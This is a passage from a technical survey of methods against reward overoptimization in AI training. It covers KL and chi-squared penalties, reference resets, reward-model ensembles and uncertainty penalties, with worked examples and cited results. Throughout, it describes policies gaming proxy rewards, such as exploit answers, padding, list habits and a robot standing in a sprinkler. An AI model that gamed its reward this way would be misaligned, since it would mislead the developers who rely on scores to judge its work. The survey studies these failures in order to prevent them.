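Cohen and colleagues' remedy is a *pessimistic imitator*. It keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one hypothesis gives actions A, B and C probabilities of 70%, 30% and 0%, and another gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. An ordinary Bayesian imitator that gives both hypotheses equal weight would choose C 10% of the time. The pessimistic imitator never chooses C. It chooses A 50% of the time and B 30%, and asks the person for help the remaining 20%.

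If the set contains the correct hypothesis, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. A policy's KL from the imitator is then at least as large as its KL from the person, so limiting the first also limits the second. Actions the person would never take stay impossible. By keeping more hypotheses, the designer can make the chance of losing the correct one as small as desired, but the imitator then asks for help more often.

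One drawback is that a person must be available for the system to ask. Requests become rarer, since the sum over all time of the cube of the probability of asking is finite, but there can still be many. If the probability were 1/t^0.4 at step t, the sum would be finite, yet the system would ask about 6,600 times in its first million steps. The method could also prevent a system from finding good strategies that no person would try. Nobody has tested it as a reference policy, because the exact version is impractical to compute. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but hesitate to recommend one where a mistake could be catastrophic.

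### Why chi-squared does better in the small example

A developer can also keep the reference policy and change the distance. With a penalty of λ times the chi-squared divergence, the best policy gives each answer the probability

reference probability × max(0, 1 + (proxy reward − c)/2λ),

where c is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The density ratio therefore rises in a straight line with the proxy reward, while under a KL penalty it rises exponentially. These three policies from the small example have almost the same KL from the reference:

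| Policy | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Mean true reward | Selected error | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 0.732 | 40.7% | 17.5% | 41.8% | −4.01 | 6.26 | 2.30 |
| Chi-squared penalty, λ = 0.052 | 0% | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0.47 | 0.71 | 2.34 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 0% | 99% | 1% | 0.89 | 0.14 | 2.30 |

The exploit's proxy reward is five times the good answer's. Compared with the reference policy, the chi-squared policy makes good answers 9.6 times as likely and exploits 48 times as likely, which is the same five-to-one ratio. The KL policy makes good answers 1.8 times as likely and exploits 418 times as likely. The quantilizer does best because it ignores the size of the scores and makes both ten times as likely. All three policies are about equally far from the reference policy in KL, so the differences come from how much error they select.

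The chi-squared policy's true reward peaks at 0.47 because the probability of ordinary answers reaches zero there. Until some answer's probability reaches zero, the gain in true reward equals the covariance between the proxy and true rewards under the reference policy, divided by 2λ. Weakening the penalty therefore helps up to that point for any proxy that correlates positively with the true reward. Beyond it in the example, exploits replace good answers and the true reward falls.

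This protection depends on the correlation staying positive. If the exploit's proxy reward were 10 instead of 5, the correlation would be slightly negative, and a chi-squared penalty of any strength would leave the true reward below the reference policy's. The quantilizer would still earn 0.89.

A chi-squared penalty also works in most of the heavy-tailed cases where a KL penalty fails. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, selected error is at most the standard deviation of the proxy error times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. This bound fails only if the tails are heavy enough to make the variance of the error infinite. The power-law policy that gained about 15 units of proxy reward at a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 100 million.

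Some distances, such as total variation, are worse than KL. *Total variation* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same event. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total-variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the proxy, even if the reference policy is perfectly trustworthy. In the small example, the policy that maximizes the proxy within a total variation of 0.1 moves 10 percentage points of probability from ordinary answers to the exploit, and the policy's true reward is −0.91.

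### A guarantee based on correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues derive a chi-squared penalty from their definition of reward hacking, in which optimization breaks a correlation that held under the reference policy. Let r be that correlation, and measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference policy. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward and has a variance of 1 − r². A change of policy can raise the remainder's average by at most √((1 − r²)χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. Rearranging gives

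true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

If the right side is positive, the true reward must have improved. Maximizing the right side means penalizing √χ² with a coefficient equal to the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²), so a more reliable proxy needs a weaker penalty.

In the small example, where r is 0.27, this recommended strength gives a true reward of 0.45, close to the best any chi-squared penalty can achieve. The bound guarantees a gain of about 0.20, and the actual gain is 0.36.

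But the developer has to know the correlation r, and rare exploits make r hard to estimate. In a sample that happens to contain no exploit, the proxy matches the true reward exactly, so the estimate of r is 1. The recommended penalty is then zero, and the policy would give the exploit every time.

### Comparing actions or visited states

The usual KL penalty compares the actions that the trained and reference policies would choose in the same situation. For tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues also change the penalty to compare how often the two policies visit each state, or each combination of state and action.

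A simulator of diabetes treatment shows why this can matter. The proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, so the optimized policy gives slightly less insulin at each step. Its actions stay close to the reference policy's, but the small differences add up until the patient's glucose leaves the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action distributions can give a bound like theirs. For a chatbot that writes a single answer, the two kinds of comparison are equivalent.

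Visit frequencies are hard to calculate, so the researchers train a second network to tell the two policies' behavior apart and use its output to estimate the density ratio. The estimate can be wrong, which gives the policy another learned quantity to exploit.

They tested the penalties in five settings: traffic control, diabetes treatment, a simulated pandemic whose proxy ignored the political damage from lockdowns, a chatbot with a gold reward model, and a grid world where a robot could stand in a sprinkler that made every tomato plant look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs at the best penalty strength. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

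| Setting | Reference policy | No penalty | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, states and actions | Chi-squared, states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as for actions | same as for actions |
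| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

In the glucose and pandemic settings, penalizing changes in visits instead of actions mattered more than replacing KL with chi-squared. For glucose, no strength of action penalty clearly improved on the reference policy, while both the KL and chi-squared visit penalties came close to the −43.4 achieved by training on the true reward. The gain therefore came from penalizing a different kind of change, and adjusting the strength of the action penalty could not have matched it.

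The advantage of chi-squared is less consistent. The chatbot difference of 0.13 is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. In the pandemic simulator, the best result was −10.24, from a KL penalty on states alone, still far from the −2.65 achieved by training on the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues also chose each penalty's strength using the true reward, which a developer usually cannot measure. However, chi-squared and visit penalties worked over a wider range of strengths, which would help a developer who has to guess the right strength.

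### Chi-squared in preference training

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, apply a chi-squared penalty to the direct preference method DPO. Their method, χPO, replaces the logarithm of each answer's density ratio in DPO's training loss with the ratio plus its logarithm, which amounts to penalizing chi-squared and KL together.

This one-line change limits how far a mistaken reward can push the policy. If rewards range from 0 to R, the largest density ratio is about 1 + R/β, up to a constant factor, while under KL alone it can reach about exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these values are roughly 11 and 22,000.

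An example from the paper shows the effect. The reference policy gives a decent answer, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives each of two rare answers with probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons in the data. One rare answer is worth 1 and the other 0, but the data may well contain neither, so training can pick the wrong one as the best. If that happens with n = 100, the best KL penalty yields about 0.42 and the best combined penalty about 0.48. Always giving the decent answer would yield 0.5.

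Huang and colleagues prove more generally that, with a suitable β, χPO falls short of any comparison policy by at most an amount proportional to √(C/n), where C is the comparison policy's average density ratio. The guarantee for DPO depends on the worst-covered policy that training could produce. The best β for χPO depends on C, which the developer doesn't know. The bound also grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

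They tested both methods on a 1-billion-parameter model that summarized Reddit posts. GPT-4o judged how often each summary beat a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

At their best settings, χPO and DPO were practically tied. χPO's advantage was that it tolerated a weak penalty and long training. At the same β, it also stayed closer to the reference policy in KL than DPO did, so at least part of this advantage came from moving less from the reference. Huang and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal KL.

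### Moving the reference during training

*Reference resets* periodically replace the reference policy with the current policy. In theory, they only weaken the penalty. Each round multiplies an answer's probability by exp(proxy reward/β), up to a constant, so i rounds with strength β end at the same policy as one round with strength β/i. In the small example, seven rounds at β = 7 give the same policy as one round at β = 1, and the true reward falls from 0.092 after the first round to −0.92 after the seventh.

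Training results don't match this prediction. Ackermann and colleagues trained four models to summarize Reddit posts and used an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model to judge the summaries. For three of the models, resets raised win rates against the reference summaries to 70–78%, from 54–69% with a fixed reference policy. The fourth stayed at about 82%. They also plotted gold scores against KL from the original policy for a 1-billion-parameter model, and resets did better than a fixed reference policy at every β they tried. This is direct evidence that the policy selected less error rather than staying closer to the original policy.

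They attribute the gain to continuing each round of training after the reward levels off. After each reset, the proxy reward rose quickly and the training gradient spiked. With continued training, the gradient shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's current answers, so the next round started from a region where the proxy was more reliable. This takes many more training steps. On a broader set of instructions, resets did slightly better than a KL penalty for one model and worse for two.

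### Avoiding sharp peaks in the proxy

Ackermann and colleagues' gradient regularization aims for the same effect directly. It maximizes

mean proxy reward − γ × (size of the training gradient)²,

where γ sets the strength. This favors *flat* maxima over sharp peaks in the proxy reward. The argument for flatness assumes that similar answers have similar true quality. If two nearly identical answers get very different proxy scores, the proxy must be wrong about at least one of them. A policy on a sharp peak produces many such pairs, so the proxy's error there must be large. The proof covers policies that choose continuous actions with normally distributed noise, so it applies to language models only by analogy.

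The method beat the KL penalty most clearly when the reward was easy to exploit. With a language model judging mathematics answers, it raised the smaller policy's accuracy from 24% to 41% and the larger one's from 56% to 68%. In one experiment repeated with reward models of different accuracy, its advantage was largest with the less accurate models, but resets did slightly better with the most accurate one.

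Gradient regularization also prevented some pressure from shifting between questions of different difficulty. When a model trained on harder mathematics without regularization, its accuracy on the hardest fifth of questions fell from 15.2% to 14.3% between steps 250 and 1,000, while its accuracy on the easiest fifth rose from 87.0% to 87.9%. With gradient regularization, accuracy rose in all five groups.

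These runs had no KL penalty, so the method did not explicitly limit the policy's distance from the reference. But Ackermann and colleagues compared finished runs instead of policies at equal KL, and smaller gradients might also have slowed the policy's movement. The evidence that this method reduces error at equal KL is therefore weaker than the evidence for resets.

Flatness cannot reveal every error. In the small example, if the policy's parameters are simply scores for the three answers, the gradient is zero both for the policy that always gives the exploit and for the one that always gives the good answer, so the penalty would be the same for both.

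### Penalizing only the risky part

A KL penalty discourages every departure from the reference, including departures toward answers that the proxy scores correctly. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) penalizes only text unlike the reward model's training data. The method gives the reward model a second output, which predicts the next token in that data. Training assigns the lowest possible value to tokens that the prediction gives no support, while supported tokens keep their normal value.

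The proxy made more errors on answers with unsupported tokens. It agreed with the gold model in 75.9% of comparisons when an answer contained only supported tokens, but in 58.1%, not far above chance, when it contained an unsupported one. Unsupported tokens became much more common during ordinary training as the gold score fell, but stayed rare with the new method.

Dai and colleagues also found that their policy could move further in KL from its starting point before overoptimizing than policies trained with a KL penalty could. With three sizes of proxy, it also reached a higher gold score than those policies. Moving less cannot explain the higher scores, so the policy must have selected less of the proxy's error as it moved.

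The method doesn't address errors inside the training data, and the proxy still disagreed with the gold model on about a quarter of the supported comparisons. If the data in the small example included the exploit at its natural rate of 0.1%, the exploit's tokens would count as supported, and the policy could choose the exploit every time. The method also predicts support using a neural network trained to imitate the data. Such a network rarely predicts a probability of exactly zero and may assign some probability to text that never appeared in the data, so the developer must choose a threshold below which text counts as unsupported.

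*GARDO* applies a similar idea to image generators. It ranks the images in each batch by the proxy and by two other reward models, and treats an image as suspicious if the proxy ranks it much higher than the others do. It adds a KL penalty only for the most suspicious images, about 10% of each batch. It also resets the reference policy periodically and gives a bonus to good images that differ from the rest of their group.

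The researchers trained the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on two proxies, one for rendering text legibly and one for following instructions about objects and their positions. They then scored its images with HPSv3, a model of human preferences that they had not used in training.

| Training | Text: proxy | Text: HPSv3 | Objects: proxy | Objects: HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
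| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

GARDO matched the proxy scores of training without a penalty and avoided most of the loss in HPSv3. The ordinary KL penalty gave lower proxy scores but higher HPSv3 scores on both tasks. On the object task, GARDO's HPSv3 score was below the original model's, so some exploitation remained. Part of GARDO's advantage came from its diversity bonus, since without the bonus its HPSv3 score on the object task was only 8.61.

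GARDO reached about the same proxy score as training with no penalty but lost less in HPSv3, which suggests that it exploited the proxy's errors less for the same gain. The comparison did not hold distance from the original model constant, so GARDO may also have stayed closer to it. The selective penalty depends on the two other reward models disagreeing with the proxy, so it would miss an image that all three overrate.

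## Do reward-model ensembles remove exploitable errors or leave the shared ones?

Reward-model ensembles remove much of the error that differs between models but leave the error that all the models share. In experiments, ensembles have usually beaten single reward models, but policies trained against ensembles still learned to exploit the shared errors.

### Building and combining an ensemble

To build an ensemble, a developer usually trains several reward models on the same comparisons and changes only the random seed. The seed sets the starting values of any new weights and the order in which the model sees the data. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining the members' scores:

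- Mean: take the average score.
- Worst case: take the lowest score.
- Variance penalty: take the average score minus λ times the variance of the scores.

The mean gives the weakest protection against a single faulty member. If one of five members overrates an answer by 10 points, the average rises by 2 points. The worst-case rule, which uses the lowest score, prevents overrating as long as one member doesn't overrate the answer. But it can also reject a good answer because one member underrates it.

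The worst-case rule works only if the members' scores have a common zero point, which human comparisons don't set. A member whose scores were all 3 points too low might always give the lowest score, and the other members' scores would then have no effect. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevented this by adding a small training penalty that pulls each pair of scores toward a sum of zero.

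Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula:

−β ln(average of exp(−score/β)).

When β is very large, this is the mean score, and as β approaches zero, it becomes the lowest score. If the scores are normally distributed, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. Hahami and colleagues suggest, on theoretical grounds, using the KL penalty's coefficient as β, which would fix λ at 1/(2β). Coste and colleagues often used a KL coefficient of 0.01, which would make λ 50, but they got good results with a λ of 0.5. Five members also give a poor estimate of the variance, with a typical error of about 71%.

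### The limit of averaging

Suppose each of k members has an error with variance s², and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. The variance of the summed errors consists of k variances of s² and k(k − 1) covariances of ρs². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average error:

(ks² + k(k − 1)ρs²) / k² = s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

Adding members shrinks the second term but not the first, so the variance never falls below ρs². If ρ is 0.5, the variance is 0.6s² with five members and 0.525s² with twenty, close to the limit of 0.5s².

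The formula also means that k correlated members reduce error only as much as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine language models used as judges, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) estimates that four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The study used another learned judge in place of true quality, and noise in that judge looks like an error that all four share, so the real figure may be higher.

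Averaging can still reduce selected error substantially. Gao and colleagues model the proxy as the true reward plus normally distributed noise that is independent of the true reward. Suppose the true reward and each member's error have equal variance, and the correlation between members' errors (ρ) is 0.5. For the same number of draws in best-of-n, averaging five members then lowers selected error by 33% and raises the true gain by 12%. An unlimited number of members would lower selected error by 42%.

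A developer can lose this benefit by drawing more answers. Afrin and Shihab prove that if the ensemble's average error has variance v and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, best-of-n overstates the chosen answer's quality by at most √(2v ln n) on average. This limit excludes any constant error that affects all answers to a prompt equally. When ρ is 0.5, the limit is the same for five members and 2,150 draws as for one member and 100 draws.

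Disagreement between members doesn't measure the error they share. If the members have no constant offsets from one another, the average variance among their scores is s²(1 − ρ)(k − 1)/k, where k is the number of members, s² is the variance of each member's error, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. This is zero when all their errors are identical. Afrin and Shihab also show that no other calculation on the scores can recover the shared error. If an answer's true quality were 2 points lower and every member's error 2 points higher, the scores would be the same. A developer therefore needs outside evidence of quality to tell a good answer from one that the whole ensemble overrates.

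### A second exploit

To add a shared error of this kind to the small example, suppose the reference policy also gives a second exploit, perhaps a long answer padded with irrelevant detail, 0.1% of the time, and gives ordinary answers 0.1 percentage points less often. All five members of an ensemble score the second exploit 3. Four members still score the first exploit 5, but the fifth scores it 0.

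| Answer | Reference probability | Four members | Fifth member | Mean | Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | Worst case | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 9.9% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First exploit | 0.1% | 5 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −10 |
| Second exploit | 0.1% | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | −10 |

A policy that maximizes the mean score always produces the first exploit, while one that maximizes the worst-case score switches to the second. This policy's proxy reward is 3, compared with 5 for a policy that maximizes one of the four faulty members, but both have a true reward of −10. Selected error from the first exploit falls from about 15 to zero, while selected error from the second rises from zero to about 13. The total is 2 points lower only because the members overrate the second exploit by less.

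The variance penalty has the same effect if λ is above 0.25. Below that, the maximizer stays with the first exploit. With a λ of 2, the first exploit would score −4, lower than any member's score for it. Hahami and colleagues warn that a strong variance penalty can be too pessimistic in this way.

Best-of-n gives a more favorable picture of the same ensemble:

| Draws | One faulty member: first exploit | One faulty member: second exploit | One faulty member: true reward | Worst case: second exploit | Worst case: true reward |
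|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 2.2% | 2.1% | 0.43 | 2.2% | 0.66 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 8.6% | −1.00 | 9.5% | −0.05 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 23.3% | −8.51 | 63.2% | −5.96 |
| Pure maximizer | 100% | 0% | −10 | 100% | −10 |

At 22 draws, the worst-case rule almost eliminates the first exploit, and the second becomes only slightly more common because the reference policy seldom produces it. The rule therefore reduces exploitation with little relocation. At 1,000 draws, the second exploit becomes much more common, and for the pure maximizer it replaces the first completely. An ensemble is therefore more useful when something else also restrains the policy.

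### Why a small KL penalty was still needed

Coste and colleagues' experiments fit this pattern. They repeated Gao and colleagues' design with open models, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model to label pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. They then trained ensembles of five proxies on these labels, mostly with 44 million parameters each, and optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. In one version of the data, they flipped 25% of the labels at random, because human labelers often disagree at about that rate.

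With best-of-n, the worst-case and variance rules showed no overoptimization in up to 12,500 draws, with or without flipped labels. The mean rule overoptimized when labels were flipped. Compared with single reward models, the ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones. The 75% gain is smaller than it sounds, because the ensemble's choice beat a single model's on individual prompts only about 58% of the time.

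With reinforcement learning and no KL penalty, the ensemble's worst-case and variance rules reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to do the same, which lowered its final gold score.

Coste and colleagues' measurements of disagreement suggest why the ensemble wasn't enough by itself. With flipped labels, the variance among members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean score, but only about 20% under the variance penalty. The penalty mostly kept the policy from moving toward answers on which the members disagreed, so the remaining overoptimization probably came from errors they shared. Best-of-n is less likely to find such errors because it can return only answers that the reference policy gives, whereas reinforcement learning can make very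 rare answers common.

Adding more members would probably not have removed the need for the KL penalty. Performance improved noticeably from three members to four, but usually very little from four to five. The averaging formula also predicts diminishing returns. When ρ is 0.5, adding a fifth member lowers the error variance by only 4%.

### Members with separate pretraining

The members of Coste and colleagues' ensembles all started from the same pretrained language model. Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether this makes members too similar. They pretrained five versions of T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, using different starting weights and different samples of text for each version. They then fine-tuned each version five times, which gave them 25 reward models per task and size. A *pretrain ensemble* combines five reward models from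 different pretraining runs, and a *finetune ensemble* combines five from the same run.

The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. For the largest models, accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But their scores for optimized answers differed. When one of these models picked the best of 64 summaries, its own score rose by 2.21. The score rose by 1.96 according to models from the same pretraining run, and by 1.68 according to models from other runs. Models that shared a pretraining run therefore exposed less than half as much of the inflation, with a gap of 0.25 points compared with 0.53.

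Pretrain ensembles also selected better answers. The table shows how often a larger reward model scored the best-of-n answer higher than one from the original policy, where n was 64 for summaries and 32 for dialogue.

| Task and reward-model size | Single model | Finetune ensemble, mean | Pretrain ensemble, mean | Pretrain ensemble, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% | 72.7% |
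| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% | 74.1% |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% | 79.2% |

In reinforcement learning, separate pretraining made a bigger difference for small reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues trained dialogue policies under KL penalties of several strengths. With single 220-million-parameter reward models, weakening the penalty too far lowered the larger model's score by 1.78 from its peak. The score fell by 1.46 with finetune ensembles and 0.53 with pretrain ensembles, both of which averaged their members' rewards.

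Even with separate pretraining, the policies developed habits that all or most ensemble members rewarded. About half of the dialogue policy's answers became lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length and copied passages twice as long from the original post. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained for factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which reduced the chances for error.

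These tests used the mean rule. Only three of the five members produced the list habit as strongly when used alone, so a worst-case rule might have weakened it. If every member rewards a habit, no combining rule can detect it from the scores.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected answers but underestimate it far from the training data. Reinforcement learning can push a policy that far, where the ensemble members may all extrapolate in the same wrong way. Dai and colleagues doubt ensembles on unfamiliar answers for the same reason.

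### How the two studies fit together

Coste and colleagues concluded that ensembles can practically eliminate overoptimization, while Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles only mitigate it. Their results were more alike than their conclusions, since both groups found that ensembles usually beat single reward models, and both saw overoptimization in reinforcement learning when the KL penalty was absent or too weak. Coste and colleagues made their strongest claims about best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

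The two studies also count different things as errors. Coste and colleagues used the same gold model to label the training data and grade the policy, so their results could not reveal an error that the gold model shared with the proxies, such as a preference for long answers. Randomly flipped labels make the proxies less accurate but don't consistently favor any feature, such as length. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data on dialogue and Reddit summaries and looked for strange patterns in the answers.

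In a check by Eisenstein and colleagues, the choice of grader affected how much overoptimization was detected. They had PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen the preference data, judge the trained policies. Its judgments revealed more overoptimization than the scores of the larger reward model, which was trained on the same preferences as the ensemble.

The studies disagree about which rule for combining scores is best. Coste and colleagues found that the worst-case and variance rules outperformed the mean when labels were noisy. Eisenstein and colleagues usually got their best or nearly best results with the mean, and cautious rules did slightly better only for summaries scored by smaller reward models. Both findings make sense if caution helps most when individual members make large errors that the others don't share. When those errors are small, a cautious rule gains less from blocking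 them but still penalizes good answers that one member underrates.

### Averaging weights instead of scores

Running several reward models multiplies the compute needed for scoring. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by averaging the models' weights into a single reward model. This works only if all the models start from the same pretrained model, because fine-tuning then leaves their weights similar enough to average. WARM therefore can't use the separate pretraining that made Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles more diverse. Ramé and colleagues instead varied the order of the data, the training settings and the checkpoint where fine-tuning began.

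Their theory explains how averaging weights differs from averaging scores. Suppose each training run learns to use a certain feature with probability p. In a simplified model with many runs, averaging scores gives the feature a weight of p. Averaging weights gives it p², because averaging scales the feature by p twice, once in the part of the network that detects it and once in the part that turns it into a score. If one run in ten learns a spurious feature, its weight is 0.1 when scores are averaged and 0.01 when weights are. A spurious feature that every run learns has a weight of 1 under either method, so weight averaging is better at removing errors peculiar to individual runs but does not remove errors they all share.

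When Ramé and colleagues flipped 25% of the training labels, a weight-averaged reward model memorized fewer of the wrong labels than an ensemble that averaged scores, and it was more accurate on unfamiliar summaries. In reinforcement learning with clean labels, a policy trained with six averaged models won 79.4% of comparisons against a policy trained with the best single model. Averaging ten models delayed the collapse in quality but did not raise the peak.

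The same language model labeled the training data and judged those comparisons, so the win rate can't reveal any bias the reward models learned from its labels. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every member relies on a summary's length, the averaged model probably will too. Weight averaging also leaves no separate scores to compare, so developers can't use disagreement among members as a warning.

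Other ensembles save computing resources by sharing most of one network and varying only a small part, such as the final layer. *UMM-RM* (2025), which proposes another merged reward model, cites evidence that varying LoRA adapters, which are small components added throughout the network, protects better against reward hacking than varying only the final layer.

### Shared errors in newer models

Recent results show the same mixture of real gains and shared errors. Afrin and Shihab tested every combination of five reward models on grade-school mathematics. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and the reward models chose one. On average, five models together chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single model did, and they overrated the chosen answer by less.

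In the full ensemble, the choice of rule made little difference. The mean rule chose a correct answer for 10.0% of the test problems, and the worst-case and variance rules did so for 10.8%, which is well within the margin of error. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer among their 32, and every rule chose a wrong answer for most of those problems. The language model rarely wrote correct answers, and results might differ with a stronger model.

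Studies of language models that answer or label questions show how often different models' errors coincide. They provide only indirect evidence about reward-model ensembles because they don't involve reward models or optimization.

- In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. A worst-case rule needs at least one dissenting member, and on those items there was none with the right answer.
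- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

Training data can give every reward model in an ensemble the same bias, even when labelers don't share it. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a language model so that its better answers often contained the word "AI". GPT-4.1, standing in for human labelers, preferred these answers for their quality. A reward model trained on its choices then preferred the answer containing "AI" in 76.9% of pairs with otherwise similar content. Choosing the best of 16 answers raised the share containing the word from 20% to 60%. Hahm and colleagues report that existing remedies,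 including weight averaging, did not fully solve the problem without lowering answer quality.

The word "AI" still became more frequent as the number of draws increased, even with separately developed reward models that had no preference for it. The language model's better answers tended to contain the word, so even choosing answers accurately for quality favored it. Adding accurate reward models to an ensemble would not prevent that.

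## Does penalizing uncertain rewards lower the pressure or move it to confident errors?

Penalizing uncertain rewards lowers the pressure on errors that an uncertainty estimate detects. It does nothing about *confident errors*, which are wrong scores with low measured uncertainty, and optimization can shift to them once the penalty blocks the others. Collecting labels on the policy's answers can correct a confident error, but only if the labeler judges those answers accurately.

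### Optimizing a lower bound

These penalties apply *pessimism*, the principle of maximizing a lower bound on the true reward instead of an estimate of it. Suppose each answer has a proxy reward r and an uncertainty u, and its true reward always lies between r − u and r + u. The policy then maximizes the average of r − u.

If the bound holds wherever the policy goes, the policy's true reward is at least its average lower bound. No other policy has a higher average lower bound, and any other policy's true reward exceeds its own lower bound by at most twice its average uncertainty. Therefore

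shortfall against another policy ≤ 2 × that policy's average uncertainty.

This limit doesn't include the proxy's errors on bad answers, which can be enormous as long as u is large enough to cover them. Yu and colleagues apply the principle to best-of-n and name the same two requirements: the lowered score must not exceed the true reward, and the two must be nearly equal for good answers.

The small example shows what happens when either requirement isn't met. Each column gives the answers' scores after a penalty, and the last two rows describe a system that only maximizes those scores.

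| Answer | True reward | No penalty | Accurate uncertainty | Too much uncertainty | Confident error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| Exploit | −10 | 5 | −10 | −10 | 4.8 |
| Answer chosen | | Exploit | Good | Ordinary | Exploit |
| True reward earned | | −10 | 1 | 0 | −10 |

When uncertainty about the good answer is too high, the lower bound is still valid, but the policy earns 0, less than the reference policy's 0.089. When the error is confident, the penalty doesn't help. A penalty can also help without giving a valid bound. Here, any penalty above 4.2 would put the exploit below the good answer's 0.8, even though a valid bound requires a penalty of 15.

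*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* reports 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents in grid worlds after giving less weight to uncertain rewards. Its measure of uncertainty covers both the learned model and the human preferences behind it. But giving a reward less weight is pessimistic only when the reward is positive. If an uncertain answer scores −10, shrinking the score by 90% raises it to −1.

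### Treating the proxy as evidence

An early way to estimate uncertainty was to ask which true rewards could have led a designer to write the proxy. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes a designer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The designer tests the robot on maps of dirt and grass, then deploys it on a map that also contains lava. The proxy doesn't penalize lava, so a robot that takes the proxy literally may drive through the lava.

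Their robot instead assumes that the designer chose a proxy that works well in the training environment. The probability of each proxy is proportional to

exp(β × true reward of the behavior it produces in training),

where β expresses how good the designer is at choosing proxies. The robot uses Bayes' rule to work backward from the proxy to the possible true rewards. Because the training maps had no lava, a reward that severely punishes lava would have produced the same behavior there as one that ignores it. The proxy therefore says nothing about lava, and the robot remains uncertain.

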